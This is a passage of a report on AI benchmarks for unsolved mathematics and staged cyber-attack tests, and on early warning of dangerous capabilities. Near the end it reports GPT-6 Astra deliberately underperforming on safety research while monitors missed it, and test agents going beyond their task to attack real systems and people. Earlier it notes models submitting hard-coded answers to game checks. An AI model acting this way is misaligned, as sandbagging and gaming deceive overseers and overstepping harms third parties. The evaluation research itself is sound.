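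Before the first solution, the benchmark can show only that models have not yet reached a certain level. Epoch recommends reading the results by grade, for example that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but none that would be a major advance. For its pilot, it also gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think "warm-up" versions of the problems with known solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that the models could generally solve these, which showed that they understood the instructions and helped test the verifiers. On the open versions, the models sometimes recognized that the problem was unsolved and gave up. Those failures are weak evidence about whether they could have made progress.

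It is also unclear what a perfect score would be. In his commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt writes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated", because some problems may have no answer. Epoch retires each Open Problem once someone solves it and doesn't give models percentage scores.

FrontierMath Erdős gives percentages, but published solutions will eventually enter models' training data. Epoch's remedy is to drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If it dropped all 17 solved problems, GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 3% to zero. The correction keeps the comparison fair but pushes scores back towards zero.

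### Improved bounds and special cases

Neither benchmark gives points for partial results. Problem 1 in the Erdős set concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) are one example, with a largest member of 0.5 × 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 0.22 × 2^n before GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. A model that had only lowered the fraction to 0.20 would have received no points, even though it would have beaten the human record.

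A proof that links a conjecture to a famous open problem also gets no credit, although mathematicians may consider such a link the definitive result. Some of the Open Problems ask for a new record. Epoch marks these as solved once the old record is beaten and doesn't score the size of the improvement. It notes other partial progress on the problem's page.

Evaluators could score partial results automatically by stating weaker bounds and special cases as separate Lean theorems, but they would have to decide how much credit each one earns. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, including parts and variants, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four complete problems among the nine as unambiguously solved.

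### Other tests of unsolved questions

Adamczewski and Bloom also compare their design with other benchmarks that lack a published answer key.

| Benchmark | Problems | How it judges answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 101 open problems | Programs check objects or compare formulas with precise numerical values | A match isn't a proof |
| OEIS Open | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | Lean proofs | Uncertain mathematical importance |
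| First Proof, second round | 10 problems that mathematicians had solved but not published | Expert referees read written proofs | Slow and partly subjective |

HorizonMath also uses a language model to reject formulas that merely hide the numerical answer. First Proof's problems are all known to be solvable because its contributors have unpublished proofs, so a score of zero would be easier to interpret. But the problems may be too easy for the best models. At least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions to establish this, and the work has to be repeated for every new system.

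### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three days earlier. Tao, a signatory, posted the letter in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories argue that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that mass-producing "true/false" statements could harm the field. They also argue that rushed announcements leave no time to cite earlier work, so its authors may not get credit, and that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

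Tao had separately warned that good problems could become scarce, describing them as being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, mathematicians at Caltech complained that checking and correcting AI results is unpaid and uncredited work.

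Lean reduces part of this burden, because nobody has to check an accepted proof line by line. Someone still has to work out what is new in it, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that this work has only begun for GPT-6 Astra's solutions. Epoch's rules for Open Problems give some protection for credit. Companies that buy access to the verifiers must report any success to Epoch and to the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three share the right to publish it.

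Some mathematicians disagreed with the letter's reasoning. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, accepts that there is a crisis but says that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means of solving them. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that machine-generated proofs expand the mathematical toolkit. He considers it a discovery in itself if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines.

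OpenAI's Dan Roberts responded to the criticism by saying the company wanted more dialogue with mathematicians. On 29 September, an advisory group on mathematics and AI asked laboratories not to test advanced problems on internal models that outsiders can't use. It also asked them to disclose the model, prompts, computing costs and failures behind any results they release. A week later, OpenAI released results from an internal model that had tried about 4,000 problems, and said the company had drawn on the group's advice (吕, 2026, *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI*). The Association for Human Mathematics replied in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that the company had ignored the group's central request.

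The two requests would have opposite effects on early warning. Disclosing failures and costs would give outsiders the success rates they need to track progress. But a new ability usually appears first in a developer's unreleased models, and a developer that stopped testing those models on hard problems would learn of it later. Developers could do some of this testing with unpublished problems like First Proof's, without using up famous ones, though mathematicians would have to keep supplying them.

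## Staged cyber tests and early warning of dangerous capabilities

A delay in discovering a model's new ability matters most when the ability is dangerous. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how these frameworks link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which new precautions apply.

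Precautions take time to build. A developer may have to secure its computers against theft, train the model to refuse attackers and set up monitoring. If models score zero on a test until one crosses the threshold, the test won't warn the developer early enough to finish this work in time.

### How much warning an early signal gives

Suppose a dangerous task takes skilled people T hours, and a test first gives scores above zero when models can do tasks of L hours. If the length of task that models can do doubles every D months, the warning time is

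D × log₂(T / L)

METR's latest estimate of D is 3.6 months. At that rate, a test that responds at one eighth of the threshold gives three doublings of warning, or about 11 months. The table compares the latest estimate with METR's older one of 207 days, or about 6.8 months.

| Task length at first response, as a share of the threshold | Warning if length doubles every 3.6 months | Warning if it doubles every 6.8 months |
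|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 1/4 | 7.2 months | 13.6 months |
| 1/8 | 10.8 months | 20.4 months |
| 1/16 | 14.4 months | 27.2 months |

Developers can't use all of this time. If they run the test every three months, the signal may be almost three months old when they see it. If the precautions then take eight months, they will be ready around the time the model crosses the threshold.

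The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate and that the dangerous task is hard because it is long. If the task needs a skill that shorter tasks don't, the warning may never come, or may come years too early. The calculation also assumes that the test gets the model's best performance. A weak scaffold that halves the measured task length shortens the warning by one doubling time, or 3.6 months.

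The choice of success rate can matter even more. METR's time horizons use a 50% success rate, but an attacker may accept one success in ten attempts. On the curve in the worked example of METR's method, a model has a 10% chance of completing tasks nine times as long as its horizon. So it could complete the dangerous task one time in ten once its horizon reached a ninth of the threshold, slightly before a test set to respond at an eighth gave any signal.

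### ExploitBench: five stages of an attack

Evaluators can detect progress earlier by scoring the stages of an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known security flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome and several other browsers. Each model saw the official fix for each flaw and had to attack the unfixed version with the engine's normal defences on. It had three attempts at each flaw, with 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

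ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 checkpoints in five stages, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Programs check every stage using values that change at random, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an expected answer. A review of the runs found 429 submissions with hard-coded values, and none earned credit that way.

The table shows the number of flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three attempts.

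| Model | Reaches the fault | Triggers it | Gains limited control | Gets past the inner defence | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
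| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass/fail test would have given Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, 18 passes and the other eight models zero. The stages show differences among those eight. GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and Haiku mostly stalled after triggering the fault, while GPT-5.5, Gemini, Opus and Sonnet often gained limited control but almost never got past the inner defence. The first stage does not distinguish between the models, because the repair shows them where the fault is.

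### Conditional stage rates

A conditional stage rate is the share of cases that reach a stage among those that reached the stage before it. The counts for Mythos Preview give rates of 90% for triggering the fault, 95% for gaining limited control, 60% for getting past the inner defence and 86% (18 of 21) for the last stage. Their product is the model's overall success rate of 44%. The model failed in more cases at the inner defence, where the rate was lowest, than at any other stage.

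Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview as almost certain to get past the inner defence, but they count only the 21 flaws on which it did so. It had gained limited control on 35 flaws, and on the other 14 it got no further. The inner defence was the hardest step for Mythos Preview, as it was for the public models, though Mythos Preview usually finished once it got past.

Conditional success rates often rest on few cases. GPT-5.5 got past the inner defence on 2 of 13 flaws and Gemini on 0 of 16. This difference could easily be chance, because failing on all 16 flaws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Haiku never gained limited control, so its success rate at the next stage is undefined.

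The two models' rates also cover different flaws. GPT-5.5's 15% is based on the 13 flaws where it gained limited control, and these are probably among the easier ones. Mythos Preview's 60% includes harder flaws, so the comparison understates its lead. Evaluators could correct for this by comparing the models only on flaws where both reached the earlier stage.

### From eight zeros to a perfect score

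On 1 September 2026, three and a half months after ExploitBench appeared, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. Because attacks on the flaws ExploitBench uses may have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

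Lee and Brumley had predicted something like this, calling the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models a forward indicator of what public models would reach. But that indicator relied on Mythos Preview having already succeeded, not on the partial scores of the models that had failed. Those scores showed that the public models were past the early stages, but not how soon one would get past the inner defence.

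The partial scores hinted at which public model would finish first. GPT-5.5 had progressed further on one flaw than any other public model had on any flaw, and it later completed that flaw when run in OpenAI's own agent software. Gemini had gained limited control on more flaws but completed none. One case can't establish that the furthest stage predicts success better than the average stage, but it is a reason to report both.

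### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with longer attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a company network requires 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take people 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of the scoring that groups the steps into nine milestones. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

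According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had passed before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

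The institute then built harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The run counts for that range come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
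| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

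On The Last Ones, step counts gave some warning, since Opus 4.6 was completing half of the 32 steps before any model finished. But they were a poor guide to how close a model was to finishing. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. That is only two more than Opus 4.6, which had never finished, so the two models would have looked similar to an evaluator who saw only the failed attempts.

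If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete all 32 in about 22% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 would do so in about 46%. The actual figures were zero and 30%. The samples are small, but the gap would make sense if one or two hard steps around the middle stopped most attempts, and models that got past them usually reached the end. In that case, the share of attempts that pass the hardest step would be a better warning than the average number of steps completed.

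On Zero Energy, the share of attempts that finished went from zero to 100% between two OpenAI models, so it gave no warning. Another evaluator, Irregular, found a more gradual change between the same two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
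| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges leave room for stronger models to score higher, but they don't yet show a difference between these two. The labels are also only a rough guide to difficulty, because GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the challenges labeled easy than on those labeled hard.

### Apollo's forecasts against what happened

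Evaluators have to extrapolate from scores to estimate when a capability will arrive. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this for three benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), a project with the evaluator Apollo Research. They used a straight line to predict the best model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. In tests on past results, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

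They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public scaffolds, except on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which an expert scores 1.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds | Central date for a high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
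| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best scaffolds.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. The forecast for the best scaffolds was 87%, and the six-point difference is within the method's typical error. However, the forecast assumed that a perfect model would score 100%. Given the faults OpenAI found, a model could legitimately score only about 84%, so reaching 87% would require passing some broken tasks.

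The other two forecasts are harder to check. *CT0* gives a rate of over 80% for Cybench, which would fit a rise from 66% in January to 90% in December, but that rate counts any success in three attempts and leaves out part of the benchmark. For RE-Bench, METR found in November that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks, which is consistent with the central date. But the forecast interval is nearly eight years wide, so almost any result would have been consistent with it, and a developer could not have planned precautions around it.

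The method also needs scores above zero. If every model has failed, an S-shaped curve that starts to rise next month fits the data as well as one that starts in ten years. Stage scores could supply the missing data, because researchers could fit a curve to each stage and predict when models will pass it. Pimpale and colleagues forecast only total scores, so nobody has yet shown that forecasts by stage would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's success.

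### Showing that a capability is present, and ruling it out

One verified success shows a model can do a task. To rule out a capability, evaluators need failures on many relevant tasks, evidence that the model performed as well as it could, and a reason to think the tasks cover the danger.

OpenAI applied both standards to GPT-6 Astra. Its framework has a High threshold for cybersecurity and a Critical one above it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It tightened security, monitored the model's actions and paused internal work that did not yet meet the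 new standard.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The perfect score on ExploitBench could not have established this, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in real systems. Expert-led tests gave more direct evidence, as Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The first announcement came only 25 days before the second, and the model already existed. OpenAI's lower threshold gave a longer warning, because the company had released the first model it treated as High in February, about six months before it could no longer rule out Critical. Two thresholds on the same scale work like two stages of a test if the developer uses the time between them to prepare for the second.

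In a 2025 call for proposals, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy asked for tests that could support such decisions. It wanted evaluations that resist saturation and can "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks, with tasks that would challenge world-class experts for days or more and preferably have fine-grained scores. It thought separate subtasks could help tell weak models apart, but wanted high scores to require a model to find and connect the subtasks by itself. ExploitBench and The Last Ones both have this combination of partial credit and a complete attack at the top of the scale, but neither resisted saturation for long.

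Saturation is a particular problem for ruling capabilities out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that developers justify releasing models partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. A test that a model passes can't provide that limit. Anthropic acknowledged in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation.

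Developers then have to rely on other evidence, which can be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and judged its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

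Outsiders may also be unable to check the evidence. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

### Training loss as an early signal

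A measure that is never zero would avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Each laboratory would commit not to exceed a given level, judged by loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve.

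Loss is available before anyone has built a scaffold or trained the model to act as an agent, so it could give a signal earlier than any cyber range. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on the second phase of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability. Patel and colleagues also found that a similar measure on web text was a poor guide to how models ranked on difficult benchmarks. Loss is therefore better suited to deciding when to run staged tests than to replacing them.

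### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models with a simple scaffold will reach 90% in January 2028, 22 months later than models with the best scaffolds. A government that relied on the simple-scaffold forecast would expect this ability too late.

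The best setup also differs between models. In a second version of ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley had the software prompt models to submit partial work, use their remaining turns well and continue if they stopped early. GPT-5.5 then gained limited control on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8 and had about three times as many technical failures. With OpenAI's agent software, GPT-5.5 gained that control on 20 flaws at a fifth of the cost. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability therefore has to try several setups and report each model's best result.

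Lee and Brumley argue that the public models were limited by their reasoning rather than the budget, because the number of turns they had left when they stalled varied widely. But models often stop before they have to, and GPT-5.5 improved with prompting, which shows that some of its stalls didn't mark the limit of its ability. The AI Security Institute's results also kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so its scores for models that didn't finish are lower bounds too.

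A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work than it could on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. These were research tasks, not cyber tests, but the finding is still a warning to evaluators that a frontier model can underperform without disclosing it.

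Staged scores can't show whether a model is hiding its ability. A model that deliberately underperforms could trigger every fault and then stop, and its conditional stage rates would look like those of a model that had reached a real limit. ExploitBench's checks are designed to reject false successes and can't detect false failures. As in adaptive tests, evaluators can look for failures on easy cases alongside passes on harder ones. They can also check whether the score rises sharply after a small prompt change or a little extra training, and whether the model does better on the same task when its stated purpose sounds harmless.

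All of these can have innocent explanations. Open Philanthropy listed as an open question whether extra training on examples can reliably overcome sandbagging. Until this is answered, deliberate underperformance weakens every attempt to rule out a capability, but a genuine success is still good evidence that the model has it.

### Do the scores measure real danger?

Sceptics argue that success in a simulation is weak evidence of how a model would perform against real organizations. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy, that the model's cyber safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave it a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Lee and Brumley similarly note that their own benchmark doesn't test whether an attack would work reliably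 on an unfamiliar version of the software or escape detection, so its scores don't measure real-world success rates.

Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for measuring capability, because anyone who stole the model could do the same. Safeguards also fail sometimes. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in twelve. Astra's fastest run of the attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so an attacker could afford many failures.

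Accidents during testing are the strongest evidence that models can do harm outside a simulation. OpenAI says that agents running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym compromised another company's real systems. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. These incidents don't show how often models would succeed against an alert defender.

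They also made early warning harder. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. If abilities double every 3.6 months, a six-week pause uses up about an eighth of an 11-month warning.

If a cyber range is too artificial for a success to prove that a model is dangerous, a failure there can't prove that it is safe. The Frontier Model Forum describes more realistic studies, in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack with and without a model so that evaluators can measure how much the model helps. For autonomous attacks, an institute could add a human security team to the range and record how far each model gets before the team stops it. This would make the test more realistic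 and still distinguish between models that never finish the attack.
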